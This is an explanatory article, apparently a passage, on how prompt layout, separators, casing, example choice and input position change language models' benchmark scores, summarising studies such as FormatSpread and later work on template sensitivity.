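# How prompt layout and the choice of examples change a language model's output

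## What a prompt is made of and how a model reads it

A large language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict how a text continues. The prompt is the text that a person or another program gives it, and the model's output is a continuation of that text. People use prompts to hold conversations, write code and test models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and whoever runs one must first turn each question into a prompt. They might put a colon or a line break after a heading, for example, and include two solved cases before the question or none. A human reader would treat many of these versions as interchangeable, but a model can answer them differently. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity.

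### The parts of a prompt

A common test task asks for the sentiment of a film review, positive or negative. The two prompts below adapt a small case that Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave to GPT-3, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. The review that needs a label is one word long. A zero-shot prompt, which contains no solved cases, could look like this:

```
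Decide whether the film review is positive or negative.

Review: Amazing.
Sentiment:
```

A prompt with two examples puts solved cases in front of the same review:

```
Decide whether the film review is positive or negative.

Review: Subpar acting.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: Beautiful film.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: Amazing.
Sentiment:
```

To produce such prompts for a thousand reviews, the tester writes a prompt template once, with a placeholder such as {review} where the text of each review will go, and a script fills it in. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting methods, describes a template as a function that takes an item and returns a prompt.

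| Part | In the film-review prompt | Other names in papers |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The first line | Directive, task description |
| Example | A review with its label | Demonstration, exemplar, shot |
| Test item | "Amazing." | Test input, query |
| Descriptor | The words "Review" and "Sentiment" | Field name |
| Separator | The colon and space after a descriptor, the line breaks | Delimiter |
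| Answer slot | The empty place after the last "Sentiment:" | Output field |

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, write the assembly as a formula. Let I be the instruction, c the break between blocks, p the layout of a single case, D₁ to Dₙ the examples and Dₙ₊₁ the test item. The prompt is then

I c p(D₁) c p(D₂) c … c p(Dₙ) c p(Dₙ₊₁)

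with the answer field of the last case left empty. Setting n to zero gives the zero-shot prompt. The formula also makes it plain that a small change to p, say a dash for a colon, recurs in every example and again in the test item.

Some parts of a prompt are optional. The original prompt by Zhao and colleagues had no instruction, so only the two solved reviews conveyed the task. Papers also differ in what they call a prompt. Schulhoff and colleagues point out that the GPT-3 paper used the term only for the last piece, which in a translation task is the word to be translated, whereas most papers now use it for the whole text.

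Prompts for chat models also consist of messages with roles. *PromptPrism* (2025), a taxonomy of prompts, assigns core instructions to the system message and the request to the user message. Other roles cover the model's replies and the use of outside tools. A tester could put the instruction about film reviews in the system message and the review in the user message, or put everything in the user message. Either way, software joins the messages into one text with markers at the boundaries before the model processes it, so the model receives the division into messages as part of the layout.

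### Tokens and next-token probabilities

Before the model receives this text, a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. That vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes it, the method starts from single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large body of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats. The tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to any new text, so the same text always yields the same tokens. Changing one character, however, can change the tokens well beyond that character.

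Most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so the vocabulary holds one entry for "to" and another for "to" with a space in front. The two forms of a word may also split differently. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (Land and Meister, 2026) gives the example of "together", which can be a single token after a space and two tokens, "to" and "gether", without one. Capitals add more entries. "The", "the" and "THE" usually have three unrelated numbers, and with the variants for spaces a word can appear in as many as six forms. Long words in capitals tend to be split into several tokens. According to *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 models keeps "running" whole but splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING".

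A template with "SENTIMENT:" gives the model different input numbers from one with "Sentiment:", but the answer may or may not differ. The model learns a separate vector for each vocabulary entry. The vectors for "the" and "The" may well end up similar, since both words occur constantly in similar surroundings, but the model has to learn that similarity from its training text because it isn't built into the design.

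The model uses the sequence of tokens to compute, for every entry in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Suppose that after the final "Sentiment:" it gives 0.60 to "Positive", 0.15 to "Negative" and spreads the remaining 0.25 over everything else. A tester can compare the probabilities of the two labels and record the likelier one, as Zhao and colleagues did, or let the model write and read the answer from the text. To write, the model picks a token, appends it to the input and computes new probabilities, repeating this until it produces a token that signals the end or reaches a length limit. If it always picks the likeliest token, chance plays no part. If it draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so a tester who sees two prompts disagree must first rule out random sampling as the cause.

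A stray space at the end of a prompt can make the output worse. In ordinary text, "Positive" follows a colon and a space, and the usual token for it includes that space. If a template already ends with a space after "Sentiment:", the model must continue with the form of "Positive" that has no leading space, which seldom appeared in that position in its training text.

### Causal attention

Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that vector using information from other tokens through a step called attention. For each token, the model computes three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query with another's key to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to form a weighted sum of the values. Tokens with larger weights contribute more to the revised vector.

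In most language models a rule limits which tokens take part. Number the tokens from left to right: token i can draw on token j only if j is no greater than i. This is causal attention, and it goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, the design underlying nearly all current language models. The method there sets every forbidden score to minus infinity before the scores become weights, so that the weight comes out as exactly zero. Take the review "Good acting, bad plot" and assume that the tokenizer cuts it into five tokens:

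| Token | Tokens it can draw on |
|---|---|
| 1. Good | Good |
| 2. acting | Good, acting |
| 3. , | Good, acting, the comma |
| 4. bad | Good, acting, the comma, bad |
| 5. plot | all five |

The model computes the same vectors for "Good" and "acting" whether the review goes on to praise the plot or criticize it. It can use both parts of the verdict only from "bad" onwards. As Ok and Lee (2026) explain in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, the model can use what it computed for earlier tokens when it processes a later one, but it cannot go back and update those results.

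The same holds for whole blocks of a prompt. In the two-example prompt above, the model processes "Subpar acting." without access to "Beautiful film.", but it can use the first example when it processes the second. Swapping the two therefore changes the computation for both. At the final colon, the model can use the whole prompt, but it has encoded each part without access to what follows it. This may matter a good deal when a question comes before a long passage. Designs without this restriction exist, but *Hasse Diagrams for Attention* (2026) still describes causal attention as the standard for models that generate text token by token.

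### In-context learning

The older way to make a model label film reviews was fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands of labelled reviews. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues left the weights unchanged and instead put a few solved examples in the prompt. They named this in-context learning. Earlier work on GPT-2 had tried the idea, but the GPT-3 paper studied it systematically.

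Brown and colleagues distinguished zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction, from one-shot prompts, which include one example, and few-shot prompts, which include as many examples as fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, typically enough for 10 to 100 examples. According to Barolo, GPT-5, released in 2025, could handle up to 400,000 tokens. Windows of that size have room for many-shot prompts, which include hundreds or thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues' original definition of in-context learning also covered zero-shot prompts, but the narrower sense, the use of examples in the prompt, is more convenient for studying the examples.

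Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, state it in one line:

ŷ ~ p(ŷ | d₁, d₂, …, d_K, x)

Here x is the test item, ŷ is the model's answer, and each d is an example, meaning an input paired with its correct output. The examples come from an example pool, a labelled set that is usually much larger than the prompt can hold. Everything to the right of the bar affects the probabilities, including examples unrelated to x.

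Researchers disagree about how much a model learns from the examples in a prompt. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one that it met in training. Schulhoff and colleagues call the word "learn" misleading, since the examples may only specify the task. Their reading seems likely for film reviews. The web is full of reviews with verdicts attached, so the model probably gets little from the two examples beyond which task to perform and that the answer is one capitalised word. If a tester replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "blue" and "green", however, the model could get the meaning of those labels only from the examples. A clear instruction might replace examples that only point to a familiar task, but examples that contain information the model lacks have to be correct and relevant to the test item.

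### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Different kinds of model respond differently to the film-review prompt. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, defines them as models that have had only the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next token of a large body of text. Given the two-example prompt, a base model continues the document. It may well write "Positive" and then make up a new "Review:", so the tester has to cut off the output, for instance at the first line break.

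An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests. It is more likely to treat the prompt as a question, and it may reply with a full sentence from which the tester has to extract the label. It also relies less on examples to work out what the tester wants. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) defines reasoning models as models with additional training to write out a chain of thought before the final answer. The first token after the prompt is then normally the start of the reasoning, so comparing the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" at that point is of little use. Because the reasoning comes after the whole prompt, causal attention lets the model draw on every part of the prompt as it writes, which gives it another chance to connect pieces it first encoded separately.

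One model family can include a base model, an instruct model and a reasoning model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI trained a Base model, then developed it into an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which reasons first. In other models, reasoning is a setting. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) evaluates the same models with thinking disabled and with it enabled, so a reader cannot tell from the model's name alone which kind of behaviour produced a score.

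### A score belongs to a model and a prompt

A published figure such as "85 percent on film reviews" depends on the model, the template, the examples and their order, and the method of reading the answer. Sclar and colleagues observe that researchers rarely report how they chose their templates, on the assumption that layout matters little compared with the differences between models. If that assumption is wrong, a new training method can be credited with an improvement that came from a change of template. Giving every model the same prompt does not solve the problem, because a layout that suits one model may not suit another.

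Someone building a test prompt has to make all of these choices, and it helps to make them in order. The tester first chooses the template's wording, separators and label words, then decides where the input goes relative to the question and any background text. Next the tester decides whether to show examples and how many. If there are examples, the tester chooses how to pick them from the pool (by likeness to the test item, by usefulness, for variety or at random), how to order them and where to put them in the prompt. The tester then decides how to score the answers and, last, how to compare the results with other models or methods. The order is not strict, because a later choice can limit an earlier one. For example, comparing the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" requires a template that ends exactly where one of those words would come next.

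## Choosing the wording, separators and labels of the template

Sclar and colleagues measured how much a model's score depends on choices such as whether a colon or a dash follows the word "Review". A lot of later work on templates refers to their tool, FormatSpread. It uses a grammar to generate layouts with the same meaning, then searches for the best and worst of them without running every layout on every test item.

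### A grammar of equivalent layouts

The grammar builds a layout from fields. Each field has the form

f(d) s {text}

where d is the descriptor, f changes only its casing, s is the separator and {text} is the placeholder. With "passage" as the descriptor, capitals as the casing and a colon and a space as the separator, the field becomes "PASSAGE: {text}". A further string, such as a comma or a line break, joins one field to the next. For multiple-choice tasks the grammar also generates lists of options, with labels that vary in numbering (A, 1 or I) and in wrapper, as in (A), A. or [A].

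Two layouts count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors apart from casing. The grammar never replaces a word with a synonym, so a difference in score cannot come from a change of wording. A few rules keep the layouts natural and coherent. For example, if the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match.

These two equivalent layouts come from a task in which the model reads a short passage and says whether it concerns a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion:

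```
passage:{passage}
 answer:{answer}
```

```
passage {passage}
 answer {answer}
```

Accuracy was 4.3 percent with the colons and 82.6 percent without them. The first figure is well below the 25 percent that random guessing among four categories would give, so the colons biased the model towards wrong labels on passages that it could otherwise classify correctly.

Those figures come from likelihood scoring, which takes the label with the highest probability as the answer. Sclar and colleagues also let the model write freely and checked whether its text began with the correct label. The layout with colons did better by that method, at 61.2 percent against 33.2 percent. So even for a single task, the better layout can depend on how the tester scores the answer.

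The measure of sensitivity is the spread. For layouts p₁ to pₙ, a dataset D and an accuracy m,

spread = max m(pᵢ, D) − min m(pᵢ, D)

For the two layouts above, under likelihood scoring, it is 78.3 points.

### Searching for the best and worst layout

Running 320 layouts on 1,000 items each takes 320,000 model calls. FormatSpread reduces this with Thompson sampling, a method for problems in which someone must choose repeatedly among options of unknown value, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. The procedure keeps a probability distribution over the accuracy of each layout and spends its calls where they are most likely to matter:

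1. Every layout starts with the same distribution, a Beta distribution with parameters α and 5. The tester sets α so that the mean equals x, the accuracy of the task's original layout, which gives α = 5x/(1 − x). If x is 0.6, α is 7.5.
2. The program draws one random value from each layout's distribution.
3. It runs the layout with the highest draw on a small batch of items that this layout has not yet seen, for instance 20.
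4. It adds the number of correct answers to that layout's first parameter and the number of errors to the second. After 15 correct answers out of 20, the distribution becomes Beta(22.5, 10), with a mean of 0.69.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until half the budget is gone. It then spends the other half looking for the worst layout, by picking the lowest draw each time, and keeps all the counts from the first half.

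Layouts with middling results soon stop producing extreme draws, so the method uses few calls on them. With 51,200 calls for 320 layouts, it estimated the spread to within 1 point of the true value. Dividing the same number of calls evenly among the layouts gave an error of up to 4 points.

### Results for the models of 2022 and 2023

Sclar and colleagues used 53 tasks from a public collection, 19 of them multiple-choice and 34 classification. They tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, the open model Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For each task and number of examples, they kept the examples and their order fixed, so only the layout varied.

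With ten random layouts per task, the median spread in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect.

In the wider search over 320 layouts, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 87.6. The two models' figures are not directly comparable, because Sclar and colleagues scored LLaMA by likelihood and GPT-3.5 by the text it wrote. A spread also depends on how many layouts are tested, so it is hard to interpret without that number. Going from 10 layouts to 20 should raise the spread by at least 5 points on about 17 percent of tasks.

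For anyone who compares models, reversals in ranking matter more than the size of the spread. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points with one layout, the probability that the other model led by at least 2 points with a different layout was 0.141. This was mostly not chance variation between items, since both results were statistically significant on 1,000 items in 76 percent of the reversals. LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B changed places about as often (0.140), but both results were significant in only 47 percent of those cases.

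### Which features of a layout matter

To measure the effect of each feature separately, Sclar and colleagues tested 500 random layouts on each of 31 tasks, using LLaMA-2-7B with one example in the prompt. They then grouped the scores by the value of one feature, for instance comparing all layouts that use a colon with all layouts that use a dash. Two values differ weakly if the middle halves of their scores do not overlap, and strongly if the ranges covering nearly all their scores do not overlap either.

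| Feature | Examples of values | Tasks with a weak difference | Tasks with a strong difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator after a descriptor | colon, dash, line break | 43% | 22% |
| Numbering of options | A, a, 1, I, i | 45% | 10% |
| String between fields | comma, line break, two bars | 29% | 1% |
| Casing of descriptors | Passage, PASSAGE, passage | 3% | 0% |
| Wrapper of an option label | (A), A., [A] | 0% | 0% |
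| Space before an option label | none, one, two, tab | 0% | 0% |

The separator and the numbering are the features most worth checking, but the features listed with zeros can also affect scores. Scores varied widely across layouts with different wrappers, though no wrapper was consistently better than another, because each wrapper's effect depended on the rest of the layout. Changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4 to 71.4 percent in one task, and changing "Passage" and "Answer" to capitals raised it from 37.2 to 44.1 percent in another.

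This makes it hard to improve a template step by step. Sclar and colleagues took chains of three layouts, each one small change away from the last, and measured how often accuracy rose twice or fell twice in a row. This happened in about 33 percent of chains, as often as it would if the three scores were in random order. A tester who finds that a dash works better than a colon, keeps the dash and then tests the casing may therefore do no better than one who tries complete layouts at random.

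A layout's performance on one model is also a poor predictor of its performance on another. When one layout beat a second on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B in 57 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. For Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the ranking matched in only 61 percent of cases.

### Newer models

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character between examples. They tried 30 punctuation marks and similar symbols on instruction-tuned models from 2024. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, scores varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. They could make any of the three models rank first by choosing the character. GPT-4o scored 78.6 percent with "@" between the examples and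 33.0 percent with "?".

GPT-4o's mean score over all 30 characters was 69.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the question mark's score was more than four standard deviations below the mean. Most characters must have given scores much closer to the best one. Few people would separate examples with a question mark, whereas FormatSpread tests only layouts that a person might plausibly write. But more ordinary choices, such as "&" and "#", also lowered the scores.

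Size did not reduce the spread in this experiment. On a benchmark of common-sense questions, the spread was 40 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 29.1 for the 8B model. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, reached a different conclusion about size with a different kind of measure. They tested 50 open models with five templates that differed in details such as letter case and separators, and examined how each model combined the words of a question as well as its final answer.

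Their method hides some of the words in a question and its options and records v, the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer. For two words, the interaction is

I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

This is the effect of having the two words together beyond what each contributes alone. The general formula extends the same alternating sum to any set of words S:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) v(S′), summed over all subsets S′ of S

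If an interaction has strength a under one template and b under another, its relative change is |a − b| divided by the average of |a| and |b|. This is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the sign flips. A model's sensitivity is the average relative change over all interactions of noticeable strength, all questions and all pairs of templates.

In one example from the study, the model had to choose which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched its choice from the correct option to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" fell only slightly, from 0.624 to 0.608, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", on which the correct answer depends, fell from 0.518 to −0.059. Interactions among many words were also the least stable across the study as a whole.

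The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75 on this measure, so even the steadiest, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was well above the midpoint. Most of the noticeable interactions changed sign, or changed strength by more than a factor of two, even when the final answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability. It may also mean that models can reach the same answer in several ways, which would be less of a concern for a tester who only needs the answer. However, models with high values also gave less consistent answers across templates.

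Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

- Instruction-tuned models were almost always less sensitive than the base models they came from.
- Within a model series, larger models were less sensitive.
- Dense models, which use all their weights for every token, were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. The difference remained between models that use a similar number of weights per token. Qin and colleagues suspect that a change of template sends the same question to different subnetworks.
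- Adding examples lowered sensitivity, and for most models the first example brought the largest drop.

The result on size is compatible with what Sclar and Su found. The average difference between pairs of ordinary templates can shrink as models grow, while the gap between the best and worst of 30 separators stays wide because one odd separator still causes a failure. A larger model is probably safer with a conventional template, but an unlucky choice of template can still make it fail.

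*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested larger differences of format by giving models the same facts about an invented world as markdown with headings and bullet points, plain text, prose or a table. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models. Recall stayed near its maximum up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, recall differed by format, and for one model the best and worst formats were 48 points apart at 128,000 tokens. The best format for one combination of model and length was the worst for another.

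In a second experiment, Eliav gave the models between 10 and 160 rules to follow at once. With 80 or more rules, no model gave a perfect response in any format. No model did reliably better with markdown, a common choice for long instructions, and the larger Qwen model did better with plain text. The more elaborate formats also used 22 to 37 percent more tokens than plain text.

Format seems to matter most when the task is near the limit of what the model can do. This is partly because a model that answers nearly every question correctly in every format can't have a large spread in scores. A small spread on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Eliav compared whole formats, not single characters, so these results don't show whether a stray colon can still lower such models' scores by many points.

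### Why equivalent layouts lead to different answers

Changing the layout changes the tokens, and the effect persists to the point where the model computes its answer. Sclar and colleagues took the vector LLaMA-2-7B computed at the last token of each prompt and trained a simple classifier to guess which of ten layouts the prompt had used. With the vector compressed to 100 numbers, the classifier was right at least 98 percent of the time on every task. Tasks whose layouts were easier to tell apart when the vector was compressed to two numbers also tended to have a larger spread in performance across layouts, with a correlation of 0.42.

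Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, connect such differences to the output with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function by a straight line near one point. Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors that a layer computes for two prompts with the same meaning, let Δh be the difference between them, and let g be the gradient, which measures how fast the log probability of the answer changes as h₀ moves. Then

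change in log probability ≈ g · Δh

and the size of the change is at most ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖, the product of the two lengths. If a model mapped equivalent prompts to nearly the same vector, Δh would be close to zero and the answers would have to agree. An image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison did something similar, since through most of its layers it drew pictures of the same class closer together. In the language models, equivalent prompts moved apart. In Llama3.2-3B the distance grew from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last, and the bound grew with it even though the gradient fell.

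The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A high upper bound allows a large difference in the output but doesn't guarantee one, and a straight-line approximation is least reliable when the two points are far apart. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length one. That limits any distance to 2, so a distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, and some of the growth may reflect longer vectors in later layers. Liu and Chu also tested the causal claim by forcing Δh to zero at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. This supports their account, although making two internal states equal would almost certainly bring the outputs closer anyway.

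In Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved the vectors furthest, followed by stray spaces, wrong capitals and extra punctuation. Replacing words with synonyms moved them least. Liu and Chu's explanation is that a misspelt word breaks into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most of the tokens intact. Reordering a template's tokens also moved the vectors more than replacing one token with a synonym. All the models in this study had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the ranking may not hold for large ones.

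Liu and Chu also found that in most models the choice of template explained more of the variation in the correct answer's raw score than the choice of question did. This is less serious than it sounds, because a template that raised the scores of all four option letters equally would add a lot to that variation without changing any answers.

### Templates and test items interact

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, gives a reason to expect little from searching for the best template and using it throughout. The thesis covers two Llama and two Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 11 datasets with 5 to 15 human-written templates each. The templates differ in wording, structure and punctuation.

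The thesis compares two gaps. The global span is the difference between the average scores of the best and the worst template on a dataset. The local span takes the gap between the best and the worst template separately for each item, then averages those gaps. The interaction fraction is

1 − global span / local span

Suppose there are two items and two templates. If template A gets both items right and template B gets both wrong, both spans are 1 and the fraction is 0, so the tester should use A. If A gets only the first item right and B only the second, both templates score 50 percent. The global span is then 0, but the local span and the fraction are both 1. Whether the model gets each item right depends on the template, but the average scores don't show this.

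Averaged across datasets and models, 54 percent of the per-item variability, measured this way, came from particular pairings of template and item rather than from templates that were better or worse overall. The fraction was above 70 percent on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, and on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was about 15 percent on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a text, because a few templates did badly on nearly all items.

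A high fraction can arise because certain templates suit certain kinds of question, or because the model is close to undecided on some items, so that almost any change can tip the answer. The measure counts both as interaction. In either case, picking the template with the best average leaves much of the variation in place, and comparing averages understates how often the template changes individual answers.

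### Training on many templates

Developers can also try to make the model less sensitive to the template. The simplest way is to show it each training task in many templates. Sadrieh fine-tuned the four models on up to 48 datasets and compared several ways of doing this. Mixing all templates at random gave the highest average score on three of the four models, 1.4 to 2.6 points above training with a single template, but it did little to make the answers to individual items more consistent.

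The thesis traces part of the problem to conflicting gradients. During training, a gradient specifies the direction and amount by which to change each weight. When the smaller Llama model processed the same items in several templates, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs on 57 percent of the weights. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their magnitude. The conflict was not extreme, since random signs would produce conflicts among five templates on about 94 percent of the weights, and the gradients pointed in broadly similar directions.

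Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES resolves the conflict weight by weight. For each template, it first sets the smallest 20 percent of the gradient entries to zero. It then decides for each weight whether the positive or the negative entries have the larger total. Finally, it averages only the entries with that sign. If four templates give +0.5, +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2 for one weight, the ordinary average is 0.175, while Prompt-TIES drops the negative entry and uses 0.3. A variant called Prompt-DARE drops entries at random in the first step and enlarges the rest to compensate.

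On the two small models, in which training updated all the weights, both methods roughly halved the variance of an item's score across templates. This figure leaves out items that the model got wrong under every template, since those would otherwise look perfectly stable. The improvement had several costs and limits:

- The smaller Llama model lost some accuracy. The smaller Qwen model did not, and there the merged gradients gave the best average score as well.
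- The method needs a separate gradient for each template, so memory for gradients grows in proportion to the number of templates.
- It brought no advantage on the two 8B models. Sadrieh trained those with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and suspects that merging weight by weight does not suit such updates.
- Consistent answers were not always correct. In a sample of six especially unstable items, the model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template for four, and on one of the six it was wrong every time.

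Even after training, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 34 to 57 percent of a model's average score. Testers usually cannot retrain the model anyway, so they have to deal with sensitivity mainly through their choice of templates.

### Choosing a template in practice

Using the format a model was trained on makes sense when that format is known. In Sadrieh's experiments, training on many templates gave a larger advantage when the test used those same templates than when it used new tasks and templates, so familiarity helps. For a chat model, this means using the message markers its developer supplies. Developers often do not publish the prompts they trained on, so the rest of the format may be unknown.

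If the training format is unknown, a conventional layout is the best guess. Su and colleagues found that separating examples with a line break or an exclamation mark worked well across models. They also found that naming the separator in the instruction raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points. This adds only a few words to the prompt and is worth trying whenever the separator is unusual. Correct spelling and regular spacing add no length, and Liu and Chu's results suggest that errors in them affect a model more than a change of synonym does.

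The case for natural labels is based more on reasoning than on direct tests, because FormatSpread never changes the label words. A label such as "Positive" needs no explanation, unlike an arbitrary code such as "blue". Labels can also fail because they are impossible to guess. Sadrieh discarded a template in which the model had to say what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for, and the expected answer was "other location". A model could interpret the question correctly, reply "a place", and still score zero. A prompt without examples should therefore list the permitted labels.

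Ordinary letters or digits are a reasonable default for option labels. In one task tested by Sclar and colleagues, replacing I and II with A and B raised accuracy from 36.0 to 61.4 percent. However, they picked such cases because the differences were large, and several of the best layouts they found for LLaMA-2-70B used Roman numerals.

None of these rules identifies the best template in advance, which is the main reason to test several. Sclar and colleagues consider a single layout sufficient for someone building a product who only needs one that works well enough. For claims about how good a model is, or which of two models is better, they recommend reporting the range of scores over a sample of plausible layouts. In their experiments, ten random layouts were enough to show large spreads, though ten will usually miss the extremes. Drawing complete layouts at random is better than adjusting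 one feature at a time. A tester who wants to keep the best layout should choose it on different items from those used for the final score, because otherwise the score will partly reflect luck. The sample should also include paraphrases of the instruction, since FormatSpread does not vary the wording.

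## Placing the input, the question and the context

FormatSpread varies punctuation and casing but keeps the parts of a prompt in the same order. The tester also has to choose that order. The question "Is this review positive or negative?" can come before or after the review, and a long passage can come before or after a question about it.

### Counting the possible positions

*Do Prompt Positions Really Matter?* (Mao, Middleton and Niranjan, 2023) took templates from earlier papers and moved their fixed words to different positions around the input. It used two styles of template. A cloze template contains a blank for the model to fill, as in "I love this movie. Overall, it was a ____ movie." A prefix template puts the whole input before the answer, as in "I love this movie. Is this review positive or negative?"

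The number of possible positions for a cloze template is

m × (2ⁿ − 1)

where m is the number of ways to arrange the input and the blank, and n is the number of gaps where fixed words can go. With a single input sentence, the blank comes either before or after it, so m is 2. Two pieces leave three gaps (before, between and after), so n is 3. The fixed words can occupy any combination of gaps except none at all, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations for each arrangement and 14 positions in total.

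Some tasks have two input sentences, such as a premise and a hypothesis. Mao and colleagues kept them in their usual order, so the blank can go before, between or after them, and m is 3. The two sentences and the blank leave four gaps, which gives 3 × (2⁴ − 1) = 45 positions. A prefix template has no blank, so it has only 3 positions for one sentence and 7 for two.

Mao and colleagues then trained RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in blanks, on the cloze templates and T5-Large on the prefix templates, using 16 to 128 examples per label. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions for handwritten templates, averaged over five samples of training data.

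| Task | Cloze, 16 per label | Cloze, 128 per label | Prefix, 16 per label | Prefix, 128 per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 5.1 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| CR (sentiment of product reviews) | 3.3 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| TREC (type of question) | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 17.8 | 18.1 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no question about a passage) | 14.8 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 2.7 |

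More training data nearly removed the effect for single sentences, but it mostly remained for pairs, and on RTE the spread did not shrink at all. Part of this difference comes from the larger number of positions tested for pairs. But pair tasks also require the model to relate two texts, and later experiments suggest that order matters most in such tasks.

The positions used in earlier papers were often not the best ones. On RTE with 128 cases per label, another position beat the usual prefix template by 3.8 points. That figure probably overstates the gain, because Mao and colleagues used the test items to pick the best position. No position was best on every task. On BoolQ with 32 cases per label, the best cloze template was ungrammatical. It put "Question: ?" and "Answer: ." between the passage and the question, and beat the normal version by 3.8 points.

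### Larger and instruction-tuned models

Mao and colleagues tested larger models by prompting alone, without training. They used ten tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and knowledge problems, and put the fixed words before the input, after it or on both sides. The Flan models in the table are instruction-tuned versions of the models above them. Each figure is the spread in points, averaged over the ten tasks.

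| Model | Three examples, direct answer | Three examples, step-by-step reasoning | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B | 7.4 | 3.0 | not reported |
| Flan-T5-3B | 7.3 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| T5-11B | 4.4 | 7.0 | not reported |
| Flan-T5-11B | 6.9 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 10.3 | 4.9 | 10.0 |
| Flan-LLaMA-13B | 7.4 | 4.9 | 11.8 |

Neither model size nor instruction tuning reliably reduced the spread. Most of these tasks have 250 questions, so a spread of 2 points amounts to five answers. Many of the smaller differences could be chance, but the largest could not. On a film recommendation task with no examples in the prompt, Flan-LLaMA-13B's accuracy varied by 38 points across the three positions. When LLaMA-13B reasoned step by step on the same task, listing the candidate films before the request to find a similar one raised its score by 15.2 points.

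Mao and colleagues suspect that models do best with the positions that were most common in their training. Most of the templates used to train the Flan models on SST-2 put the review between the task description and the options, while those for summarising news often start with the article. Position made little or no difference to the Flan models' results on SST-2. That fits the explanation, but because these models had trained on SST-2, they may also have learned the task too well for any template to matter.

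### Passage first or question first

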